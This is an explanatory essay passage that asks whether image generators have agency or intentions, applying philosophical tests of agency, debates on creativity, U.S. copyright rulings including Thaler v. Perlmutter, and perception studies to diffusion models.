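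A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it changes its position relative to the sugar, and swimming the wrong way is bad for the bacterium itself, which may starve. By contrast, a crooked nose in a generated portrait is bad for the person who wanted the portrait. The mistake doesn't change the denoiser's weights, and nothing the denoiser does helps to keep it running.

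Bare and tuned models therefore fail. A planning product regulates its exchanges with the world slightly, for instance when it decides to search the web, but it fails the other conditions. The loop has no clear boundary, though some loops help to sustain themselves. Botto's sales, for example, can pay for its next pictures. This is about as close as any of these systems comes to an organism finding food, but the system doesn't learn to do anything differently after a week of poor sales.

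One objection is that survival is the wrong kind of norm, since people sometimes die for a cause that is still their own. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, arguing that each of these conditions depends on a reference frame, a set of choices about how to describe the system. For example, the denoiser acts on its surroundings at every step if the half-made picture counts as part of them, but if the picture counts as part of the system, nothing outside changes until the end.

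### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The definition is meant to separate systems that act for the sake of an outcome from things that produce it by luck. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

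Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. It might know because it has learned from repeated trials. The adaptation shows that it was going right for the sake of the cheese.

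A thermostat fails this test by itself. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished system, whose weights no longer change.

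### The attractive face in the causal test

The pull towards attractive faces shows how this works. Take the earlier example, in which a user asks for a plain face and the original model draws an attractive one 10% of the time. The reward model scores attractive faces higher by 1, and with β at 0.5 tuning raises their share to 45%. During training, drawing an attractive face has the effect of raising the score. One can reverse that effect, so that attractive faces score lower by 1, either before tuning or after it:

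| When the effect of an attractive face changes | Share of attractive faces |
|---|---|
| Never | 45% |
| Before tuning | 1.5% |
| After tuning | 45% |

The first change produces a different model, so the tuning process adapts, but the second has no effect because the finished model no longer receives a score. It would draw the same faces even if every user had come to hate them. These figures come from the ideal formula, but real models behave roughly this way, since versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on different scores tended to produce different kinds of images.

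A tuned model responds to changes while it generates, but this is different from adaptation. If someone alters a half-made picture, the denoiser produces a different estimate, just as a thermostat responds when the room gets colder. The causal test is whether a system responds differently when the consequences of its response change. Suppose a programmer reverses one sign in the software, so that each step moves the frame away from the denoiser's estimate. The denoiser would keep estimating clean pictures from an increasingly ruined frame, because it cannot detect what the software does with its estimates.

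A product that plans its images before drawing them could notice a fault and adapt to it while generating. Suppose the drawing stage put everything meant for the left on the right. A product that looked at its first draft might then write "right" in the next plan to get something on the left. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published such a test, but language models can often adjust when someone tells them that circumstances have changed, so planning products partly pass this test of agency.

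The loop of user feedback and retraining passes the test more easily than any single model, because retraining is part of the loop. If users start rejecting warm light, later models draw less of it. The best objection to the test is that its result depends heavily on how much of a system's origin one includes. For example, a thermostat counts as an agent if we include its designers, although the device itself is the same either way.

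### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a test for whether an agent intends a particular outcome. They wanted a definition that fits the philosophy of intention and that researchers can apply to real AI systems. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed.

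Their example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. Say that growth is worth 10 to her and that watering costs her 1. These numbers are invented. Watering gives her 9, and doing nothing gives her 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, doing nothing would give her 10, so growth was her reason. Now suppose that watering also wets her boots. If her boots were certain to get wet anyway, doing nothing would still give her 0, so the wet boots were a side effect. In general, she intends the set of outcomes *Y* with plan π if, for some other plan π′,

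average utility of π ≤ average utility of π′ when *Y* turns out as it would under π

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps the boots from joining the plants.

Utility here means how good the result is by the agent's own standards, which researchers can rarely determine by inspecting a network. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a behavioural test, in which a system shows evidence of intent if it changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. In the video game CoinRun, one program always ran to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had been during training. It kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints and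 stopped when the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

The behavioural version of the test can misidentify intentions. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have changed what GPT-4 took the text to be, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the related worry that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt.

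This problem is worse for image models. One might try to guarantee an attractive face by prompting a tuned model with "an unattractive face, which an editor will later make attractive". A text encoder would probably treat the added words as more description, so the face might come out prettier without the model understanding the guarantee. The untuned model fails the test because it gives no sign of having preferences between outcomes. The result for the tuned model is undecided until someone finds out whether it uses an internal standard for faces.

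The planning product can at least read a guarantee, such as a user's statement that the printer will add the full moon to the poster, and it could leave a space for the moon in response. If it left a space only for the moon the printer was adding, that would be good evidence that it had been including that moon in order to have it on the poster. GPT-4's behaviour with the banana makes this result plausible, though it doesn't show that a written plan controls a picture.

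The loop passes the behavioural version of the definition. If an app gave every picture a golden tint, users could no longer pick the warmer one, and later models would stop drifting towards warmth. But the loop fails the original definition, because nothing at the level of the loop represents golden light and prefers it. Users have their own reasons for picking each picture, and those reasons need not include what later models will draw.

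### Learning that one thing leads to another

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks at how a system came to act as it does to explain why a program that learns to play video games seems to be an agent, while one that learns to label photographs doesn't. The labelling program is told the right answer for each photograph, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. The game player has to learn that a move that scores nothing now can lead to a position where it scores later. For Butlin, an agent must have learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to how an action can help by making later success possible.

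Ordinary diffusion training resembles the labelling case. The program supplies a noisy picture and the right answer, and the next picture does not depend on the denoiser's estimate. During generation, each estimate does affect the next input, but the bare model never learned to use that. Butlin does not count basic language models as agents for the same reason.

Some models tuned with reinforcement learning across the denoising steps have a surprisingly good case for passing Butlin's test. Each step affects the next, and training makes early steps more likely because of the final images they lead to. Giving every step the same final score is a crude way to do this, but Butlin accepts a similarly crude method in games. He also says that a system remains an agent after its training stops, because its actions still result from the right kind of history. A finished model could therefore pass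 Butlin's test but fail Kenton and colleagues' test.

But this depends on treating each denoising step as an action. If the action is producing a whole picture, the model receives a prompt, acts once and gets a score, and the next prompt is unrelated. Butlin says systems that solve such problems generally aren't agents. A fast generator that draws in a single step would fail under either definition of an action, even if it drew the same attractive face. It would be strange if the number of steps determined whether a model had a goal, so the tuned model should be rated no higher than "partly met".

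The best objection to Butlin's view is that it allows two systems to behave identically when only one of them is an agent. If someone trained a second model to copy the game player's moves from examples, he would say that only the original player is an agent. He accepts this. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance, wouldn't be an agent at first, though many people will find this consequence of his view harder to accept than he does.

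Whether planning products qualify as agents depends on how they were trained, which the companies haven't described in enough detail. If developers rewarded the whole sequence of planning, drawing and checking, the product would probably qualify. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search through future steps may act for reasons. Writing a plan isn't that kind of search, but comparing several possible layouts by their likely results would be closer. The loop doesn't qualify, because each round rewards pictures for being picked, not for improving later rounds.

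### What a model represents before it draws

A system must represent an outcome before bringing it about to have a goal in the sense defined at the start. Pearson and colleagues claim that AI systems seem unable to form even an approximate mental representation of their outputs before producing them. Researchers can check part of this claim by looking inside a network.

In the influential early study *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg applied probes to Stable Diffusion. Probes are simple programs that learn to read one kind of information from a network's internal activity. They could recover how far away different parts of the scene were and which parts belonged to the main object, even in the early steps, when a person would still have had trouble making out the picture. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers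 also changed the internal activity. The finished picture changed to match, although the prompt and the starting static stayed the same.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), Berk Tinaz, Zalan Fabian and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi separated the activity of a Stable Diffusion model into many recognisable concepts. Before the first denoising step was complete, they could predict the image's general composition surprisingly well from where these concepts were active. Changing the activity early on could alter the composition, while changes in the middle mainly affected the style and changes near the end affected only small details of texture.

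Newer diffusion transformers may form an image's layout differently. Kang and colleagues did not test for depth, but their results under heavy noise suggest that the early layout may depend more on broad regions than on detailed relations between objects.

Pearson and colleagues are wrong about at least some image models if "represent" means carrying usable information about the coming picture. They may instead mean a conscious mental picture, which a probe can't detect. Even a detailed representation of a scene wouldn't show that the model wants it, since a weather forecaster can represent tomorrow's storm in detail without wanting it to happen.

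The denoiser is trained to estimate the picture behind the noise, which makes it a kind of forecaster. But the surrounding software then moves the frame towards the forecast, which helps to make it true. To tell a forecast from a goal, one could move the main object in a half-made picture and check whether the model's internal layout changes. A forecaster would revise the layout to fit the new position, whereas a system with a goal would keep the old layout, at least for a while, and try to move the object back. Experiments that altered the layout show that it guides the picture, as a goal would have to, but not that the model would keep the layout and move a displaced object back.

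### Conscious desire

Some philosophers say that even a model that moved the object back wouldn't be acting intentionally unless it consciously represented the result and desired it. Many writers on creativity use this demanding notion. Dung explains one reason for being this strict. The brain constantly calculates how to move the muscles, and a person can't notice or reflect on these calculations. If representing an outcome and acting on it were enough, these calculations might count as intentional actions too.

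Dung suggests that a system can be an intentional agent without being conscious if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though he calls the role of consciousness an open question. Like the stricter account, his proposal excludes the muscle calculations, but it is easier to test. The main difficulty with the stricter account is that there is no agreed way to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

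The bare model fails the test of conscious desire because it gives no sign of desire at all. The result is undecided for the tuned model and the planning product, though there is no strong evidence of conscious desire in either. The loop includes many conscious people, but their desires are not the loop's, and there is no reason to think the loop has an experience of its own.

### What a system says about itself

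Asking a chatbot why it drew a picture a certain way doesn't settle whether it had an intention. It might say that it chose golden light because it wanted the room to feel welcoming. But its language model was trained on an enormous number of sentences in which people explain pictures this way, so it could produce this explanation whether or not any such wish guided the drawing.

Bayes' rule shows how little the sentence is worth. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the system had the intention. Suppose also that it would give this explanation 90% of the time if it had the intention and 80% of the time if it didn't. After hearing the explanation, the chance is

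0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. A denial is equally weak, since a company can train its chatbot to deny having wishes.

In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought that intentional action depends on what she called practical knowledge. A man sketching a robot has this knowledge if he knows what he is drawing and why without having to watch his hand. If an AI tool shades the robot's arm, he may have to say that he doesn't know why it looks that way. Zhang and Varshney argue that the tool can't supply the missing reason either, because its explanations only simulate giving reasons.

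They rest this on the claim that AI isn't conscious, which they assume more than they show. Anscombe's idea is still useful for distinguishing a planning product from a chatbot that only sends a prompt to a separate image model. A planning product that wrote "full moon in the centre" can report that part of the plan without looking at the picture. To test whether such reports are accurate, researchers could secretly change the plan to put the moon on the left before the drawing stage, then ask the product why it is there. An explanation that mentioned the altered plan would be better evidence of accuracy than a fluent one about balance and calm.

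### Which unit is the agent

Theories of distributed agency, which place agency in people and technologies together, are better understood as a claim about what to test than as another test. According to Arielli, distributing agency this way doesn't give the technology agency of its own. One can apply the earlier tests to the denoiser alone, to the denoiser with a reward model attached, to a whole product, or to a product and its user.

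The result of a test of agency can depend on which parts of a system are tested. PixArt-α drew an unattractive face when it worked alone, but with ReNO attached it searched for attractive ones. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar pair, in which one program recommends actions and another follows them. Researchers who studied only the first program could conclude that nothing in the system was trying to influence the world, although the two together plainly were. Kenton and colleagues also note that whether researchers find any agents may depend on how finely they divide a system.

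Tests of agency can be too easy to pass. A car with a driver can pass every test in this section, since it avoids obstacles, finds new routes and has a conscious occupant who wants to get home, but we learn nothing new about the car from this. Similarly, a user who keeps rejecting pretty faces until she gets a plain one forms a goal-directed system with her image generator, but the goal is hers. The sociologist Bruno Latour counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, and by that standard even the random seed would qualify.

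A claim of distributed agency is more interesting when the whole pursues a goal that none of its members pursues separately. One could test for this by replacing the members. An airline can change the whole crew and the flight still reaches Lisbon, because the schedule, charts and training direct whoever is on board. If an image loop kept returning to golden light after new users with different tastes had joined, and found new ways to do so when developers blocked the old ones, that would be some reason to say the loop itself had a goal. For users with fixed tastes, the curation equation instead predicts that the pictures would gradually shift toward what the new users like.

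The table covers the bare and tuned models as finished systems, without their training processes. "Partly met" means a candidate meets some of the conditions or meets them only on some descriptions, and "undecided" means the evidence needed to decide is missing.

| Test | Bare model | Tuned model | Planning product | Loop of model and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: beliefs and desires predict better than the design | Not met | Partly met | Met | Not met |
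| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: an individual that acts on its surroundings by its own norms | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have different effects | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| Ward and colleagues: acts for the sake of the outcome | Not met | Undecided | Partly met | Not met |
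| Butlin: has learned what its actions lead to | Not met | Partly met | Undecided | Not met |
| Conscious desire for the result | Not met | Undecided | Undecided | Not met |

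## Whether making art requires intention

Conscious desire, the last test in the table, comes up most often in arguments about art. Many philosophers hold that nothing can be creative without it. If they are right, calling an image generator creative implies that it has intentions.

### The argument from accidents

Researchers usually call a product creative if it is both original and valuable. Pearson and colleagues note that some philosophers also require its maker to have consciously intended it. In a well-known argument for this requirement, the philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over a set of paints while walking through a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original painting. Gaut says this person wasn't creative, because the painting was pure luck. He also denies that a tree with an elegant canopy is creative, since a tree has no beliefs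 or desires and so isn't acting.

The philosophers Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that to call someone creative is to praise them, and that it makes no sense to praise those who aren't responsible for what they do. They also say that "This sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense because the process behind a sunset involves no relevant agency.

If creativity requires conscious intention and an image generator has none, then it isn't creative, however good its pictures are. The psychologist Mark Runco accepts this argument and calls what AI does "pseudo-creativity". But the claim that generators lack intentions is a premise of the argument, so the argument can't be evidence for it. Someone convinced that a generator is creative could accept Gaut's condition and conclude that the generator must have intentions.

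Gaut's example also leaves open what disqualifies the person in the studio. She didn't intend to paint, but she also couldn't do it again, since knocking over more paint would normally just make a mess. An image generator, by contrast, can produce a passable woodcut of a harbour many times in a row, so its success isn't a fluke, whether or not it intends anything.

People can praise a thing without holding it responsible, as when they praise a knife for its edge, so the argument from praise is weaker than it looks. Pearson and colleagues suggest that calling a generator creative expresses approval of what it can produce, without implying that the generator deserves credit.

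### Creativity without intention

The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan thinks something can be creative without being accidental or intended. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, so the harmony isn't an accident, but the guitar didn't intend it. Langland-Hassan says training tunes a neural network in a similar way. He says experience and genes have likewise tuned the songwriter Neil Young, whose songs can come from his subconscious without being flukes.

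He also argues that artists often work without conscious intentions. Artists do produce many details this way, but a songwriter who wakes up with a melody in her head still decides to keep it and build a song around it. Such examples show that intention needn't come first, but they are weaker evidence that artists can do without it entirely.

Pearson and colleagues like the idea of tuning but find it too vague. A machine that made one fine painting and then broke down might just have been lucky, and one that made the same painting over and over wouldn't seem creative either. They propose that creativity is an ability, which a system has if its internal organisation would let it repeatedly produce new and valuable things, and not merely at random.

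On this account, an intention is evidence of creativity but not a requirement. A billiards player who names the pocket before each shot gives spectators good evidence of her skill, because a lucky player couldn't keep doing it. A player who says nothing may be just as skilled, and spectators can find out by watching more shots. For creativity, the evidence can include repeated success, controlled unpredictability, a stated intention, an explanation afterwards, knowledge of what a system was built for, and adaptation to obstacles. None of these is necessary. Emily Brontë, for example, published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she planned it carefully and solved many smaller problems along the way, so we can infer she could have written another.

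Image generators meet this standard unevenly. They reliably produce new pictures, but the models that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues tested usually depicted success as a man in a suit at an office desk, much like the machine that keeps making the same painting.

Adaptation to obstacles is also rarer than Pearson and colleagues suggest. Their example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They say it refines pictures that don't fit the prompt, but the second network is normally used only during training, so it doesn't check a user's picture. ReNO is a better example, because it keeps adjusting the random noise it starts from to raise a score.

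Pearson and colleagues call generative AI creative while holding that it lacks intentional agency. If they are right, a system can be creative without intent, and we can't infer an intention from the quality of a generator's pictures. They also say that a creative system must be goal-directed, but they use this to mean the opposite of random. That definition is too loose, because a guitar's harmony isn't random even though the guitar has no goal.

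### Counting the phrase "creative AI"

Gaut, Paul and Stokes rely partly on what sounds right to say, so Pearson and colleagues checked how people use the word "creative". They counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in two large collections of English text. In Google's collection of books, which they searched from 1900 to 2022, use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. It also rose in a collection of online newspapers and magazines, for which they report results from 2010 to 2022.

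Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these writers may have been denying that AI can be creative, or just describing the debate. Even those who meant that AI can be creative may not have thought about it carefully. They therefore call the results suggestive but not conclusive.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the count. "Creative AI" can mean software for creative work, as "medical AI" means software for medical work. The phrase would also become more common if people wrote more about AI, even if they were no more willing to call it creative. Dividing the count by all mentions of AI would correct for this. The figures also stop in 2022, the year image generators became widely known.

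The counts are still a fair challenge to the claim that people would never talk this way. They can't show whether a generator has intentions, and Pearson and colleagues don't use them for that.

### What makes an intention artistic

Making art might require intention even if creativity doesn't. In *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019), McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings argue that an artist must be free not to make art. A person can decide to become an accountant instead, but software built to generate pictures has no choice. They don't rule out a future system having this freedom, but they found no sign of it in GANs, the leading image models at the time.

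The freedom to choose whether to draw seems to matter more for being an artist than for intending a particular picture. A prisoner forced to paint a prince's portrait can't refuse, but she still decides where the light falls and means it to fall there. So the fact that an image generator can't choose whether to draw doesn't show that it has no intentions about what it draws.

Some products refuse to draw certain things because their developers trained them to or added filters. A more interesting case would be a system that could draw, write or do nothing, and that sometimes gave up drawing for reasons its developers hadn't supplied.

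*The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) reports the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann's view that art is "an interaction between social agents" and that image models, like cameras, are tools with which people make art. This explains why a child's clumsy drawing can matter more to her grandmother than a perfect print, since the child made it for her. An image model on its own has no such relationship with the person who receives its picture.

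The comparison with a camera works less well. A photographer can usually see a face before she photographs it, whereas someone who types "a woman reading" gets a face that nobody has seen. Hertzmann's view also concerns what makes something art, which isn't quite the same as what makes it intentional. A castaway who scratches a whale on a rock, expecting no one to see it, surely intends to draw a whale. If people came to treat some chatbots as friends, his view might imply that the chatbots' pictures were art, even if the way they drew hadn't changed.

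*Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* (2023) is more willing to attribute artistic intentions to a machine. It relies on Dennett's idea that a system has intentions if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well. On this view, the go program AlphaGo wants to win, and one can explain a surprising move by saying that AlphaGo believes the move offers the best chance. Image generators are harder to interpret because it's unclear what they are trying to achieve artistically or which choices they have. The paper proposes treating making a picture as a series of artistic choices, with a separate network judging their aesthetic value. If one could reconstruct a picture as a series of choices that each added to this value, that would be "compelling evidence" that the system has intentions.

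But one can often invent such a series after the fact. A critic could explain the spilled paint as a bold diagonal followed by a patch of blue to balance it. A better test would be to change what the judging network scores highly and check whether the system then makes different choices. ReNO would probably pass this test, because it optimizes for whatever score its reward model gives.

The same work distinguishes systems that judge their pictures by a standard people gave them from "artistic" systems, which invent their own standards. ReNO belongs to the first group. An image generator that invented a standard and used it to choose between its drafts would be a much stronger candidate for having artistic intentions of its own.

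*Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* concedes that many philosophers think Dennett's theory describes only "as if" intentions. It also suggests that naming AI as an author or co-author could help people appreciate generated art, and that this would be harmless if it carried no moral responsibility. Even if both claims are true, naming an AI as an author to help an audience is not evidence about what the system intended.

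### Whose intention a generated picture carries

Even if the model intended nothing, the picture may still carry the intentions of the people involved. Pearson and colleagues doubt this, because neither the programmers nor the person who writes the prompt can accurately envision the result. They add that some products rewrite the prompt, which further reduces the user's influence.

People can intend a result without foreseeing its details. A potter who uses a crackle glaze intends the bowl to have fine cracks, though she can't predict where they will run. Someone who asks an image generator for a stormy harbour likewise intends the storm, even if she has no particular wave in mind. It therefore makes more sense to ask who intended each feature than who intended the whole picture.

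In *Prompting the E-Brushes*, the legal scholar Mei (2024) argues that serious users of image generators remain the "masterminds" of the picture because they adjust the prompt, reject results, edit what they keep and sometimes change their own idea along the way. On this view, the US Copyright Office was wrong in 2023 to compare them to a client who gives instructions to a commissioned artist.

One of Mei's examples also supports the other side. Mei asked ChatGPT for "an American man", and the model determined his hair, clothes, expression, age and surroundings. Each time Mei asked for him to look more American, the whole picture changed, including the man's build, age and even race. Mei takes this as proof of how much work a user must do to get a particular picture. But it also shows that a user who asks for one change may get many others she never intended. OpenAI says newer products are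 better at leaving the rest of a picture unchanged, so users may now be able to carry out more detailed intentions.

Users can also adopt results they didn't plan. Chang and colleagues interviewed 11 prolific users of image models at a technology company. Some searched thesauruses and architecture blogs for unusual words that would produce distinctive pictures. One noticed that the model drew reflections in mirrors slightly wrong, which probably nobody had intended, and deliberately made a series of pictures around this fault.

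People can keep a picture without adopting it in this way. For *Mimesis, Poiesis, and Imagination*, van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah (2025) made 417 pictures of the finding of Moses with Midjourney and kept 50. The pictures consistently showed Moses in an open basket, although in the Bible Pharaoh's daughter has to open it. The researchers chose the 50 to represent the whole collection, so they kept the open baskets without endorsing them.

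Developers usually have intentions about the pictures in general, such as making them attractive or keeping them within the company's rules, but they don't normally intend any individual picture. van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah quote Midjourney's founder, David Holz, as saying that people should think of the system as a way to augment their imagination, not as an AI "artist".

McCormack and colleagues argue that authorship of a picture made with a GAN can extend to the developers of the software and to artists who feature prominently in the training data. Christie's sold one such picture, *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, for $432,500 in 2018. The Paris collective Obvious had made it largely with code by the 19-year-old programmer Robbie Barrat, whom it didn't credit, and had trained the model on 15,000 portraits from six centuries.

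That is a good reason to credit them, but someone can deserve credit for contributing to a work without intending the result. A portrait painter in 1750 meant to show her sitter and had no intentions about the Belamy portrait. Barrat didn't intend it either, and he complained publicly when he saw it.

A generated picture can be purposeful in some places and still have features that nobody intended. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a picture of a cat that the Copyright Office made from a prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, or the human hand that appeared for no clear reason. The breed probably reflects a default, but it's hard to see whose intention the hand could reflect.

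### What the law decides

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) explains that copyright protects an AI-generated picture only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. Prompts alone aren't enough, but a person can meet this requirement by arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying a work of their own that remains visible in it.

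The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025) quotes the Office limiting its conclusion to "current generally available technology", so a product that followed prompts much more closely could lead to a different answer. The Office was deciding how much control users have, which doesn't depend on whether the machine has intentions.

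The computer scientist Stephen Thaler made nearly the opposite claim to Mei's. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the only author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture.

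In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that listed an AI system as its author. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the court looked at how the Act uses the word. The Act assumes that authors can own property and sign documents, and copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Two people can create a joint work if they intend to merge their contributions. On this last point the court wrote, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything."

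That sentence was one of seven points about the wording of the Act. The court didn't examine how the Creativity Machine works or apply any test of intention to it. It also said that none of the seven points was necessary for authorship by itself, noting that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. It concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

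Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The court didn't consider this argument, since he had given it up in the Copyright Office proceedings. The court's rule doesn't prevent people from protecting work they make with AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court said the author must be the person who created, operated or used the AI.

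The court denied Thaler a rehearing, and on March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case without giving a reason, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal leaves the ruling in place, but the justices could still consider the human-authorship requirement in a later case, as Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

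Legal authorship can be separate from intention in other cases too. When an employee draws a picture as part of her job, the Act can treat her employer as the author, even if the employer is a company and only she knew what she wanted to draw. In 1984, according to McCormack and colleagues, the Copyright Office listed a program called Racter as an author of the book *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. Changing the Act to let machines be authors would not change how the Creativity Machine makes pictures.

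## Why people see intention in generated pictures

People can see intention in a picture made without any. PsyPost's *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human and AI made art* (2023) reports on a study in which 48 people looked at 32 by 32 grids of black and white squares, some filled in by human artists and others filled with random noise by a computer. According to the headline, viewers ascribed intentions to both kinds but reported stronger emotions for the human ones. Hardly anyone would say that a noise generator intends anything, so the viewers must have supplied the intention themselves.

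People are more likely to see intention in a generated portrait than in a grid of noise, because the portrait resembles pictures that people made on purpose. Van Peursen and Entsua-Mensah argue that when we see symbolic depth or careful composition in a generated picture, we can locate it only in the observer. This claim is slightly too strong, since the user may have asked for the composition, but it fits the many details that no user mentioned.

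### Guessing who made a picture

In autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Respondents also named their favourite picture, and 76.6% of the time they said a human had made it. Other people said this about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human-made each picture looked to people in general and how often each respondent answered "human". It was about the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4), so recognising famous paintings can't fully explain it.

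Respondents who disliked AI art still mistook it for human work. Among those whose favourite picture was AI-made, 80% of people with the lowest opinion of AI art believed a human had made it, compared with 56% of people with the highest opinion.

Respondents could explain their answers for six of the pictures. Only 2.9% of the explanations used words such as "deliberate" or "thoughtful", but 68% of those came with the answer "human", compared with 50% of all explanations. This suggests that people who sensed intention in a picture tended to conclude that a person had made it. Respondents judged whether pictures had human makers, not whether machines have minds, so the study doesn't show that anyone thought a generator meant something.

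It's also unclear whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it, or the reverse. Respondents named a favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have chosen from those they already believed a human had made.

According to Pearson and colleagues, more direct evidence on how people see the machines is mixed. They cite several studies in which people tended to attribute intentional agency to generative AI. But they also cite a 2022 study by Moruzzi, in which people judged artificial agents to have much less agency and creativity than humans, and a survey in which most US residents did not believe AI was conscious.

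### How much the impression is worth

An impression of intent is evidence of intent only to the extent that it occurs more often when there is some. The blog's test allows this calculation for human authorship, because the researchers know who made each picture. Respondents answered "human" for 63% of the human-made pictures and 42% of the AI-made ones. If a picture is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a human made it, once someone has answered "human":

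0.63 / (0.63 + 0.42) = 0.60

The same calculation works for people judging their own favourites:

| Who is judging | Answer "human" if human-made | Answer "human" if AI-made | Chance that a human made it, given the answer "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all pictures | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| People judging their own favourite | 87% | 68% | 56% |
| Other people judging those favourites | 65% | 46% | 59% |

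People were more likely to think a human had made a picture if they loved it, and their judgments of those pictures were slightly less accurate. The blogger had left out AI pictures with obvious faults, so these figures may understate how well people can identify ordinary AI pictures.

Nobody can do this calculation for a generator's own intentions, because there is no agreed set of generators that have them. But there is reason to expect the impression of intention to be even weaker evidence here, because image generators learn from pictures that people composed on purpose. Their pictures would tend to look purposeful whether or not the generators had a purpose, just as a photocopy of a love letter reads as tenderly as the original whether or not the photocopier feels anything.

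The impression of intention could be better evidence if it came from watching a system correct itself, such as a product that put a missing moon back into a poster after several different disturbances.

Researchers could test how well people can spot a goal from pictures. They could show people sequences of pictures from PixArt-α, some made with ReNO, a method that steers the model towards a higher score, and some made without it. They could then ask whether the system was aiming at something. Suppose people said yes to 80% of the steered sequences and 20% of the others. If a sequence had an even chance of being steered, a yes would raise that chance to 80%.

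Experience with generators may also help. Among the 63 blog respondents who called AI art their job or greatest passion, the gap for favourites was only 7.4 points, though such a small group can't show much.

### Surprising pictures and the sense of control

Users may also see intention because a generator often returns something they didn't expect. In one common model of how people sense their own agency, the brain predicts the result of an action, compares it with the actual result, and attributes any mismatch to an outside cause. A surprising picture may therefore seem to come from someone else.

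In *Who did it?*, Didion, Wolski and colleagues (2024) tested part of this by having 28 people in the UK make 48 edits each with pictures from DragGAN. This program lets a user change a picture without written prompts by dragging one point, such as a lion's nose, to a new place. A network then redraws the rest to match.

The researchers generated the results in advance so that they could control how each one looked:

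- In realistic results, the lion or person simply moved as expected.
- In changed results, the picture still looked real, but a lion might have become a fox, or an adult a child.
- In distorted results, the face was warped.
- In abstract results, only unrecognisable shapes and textures remained.

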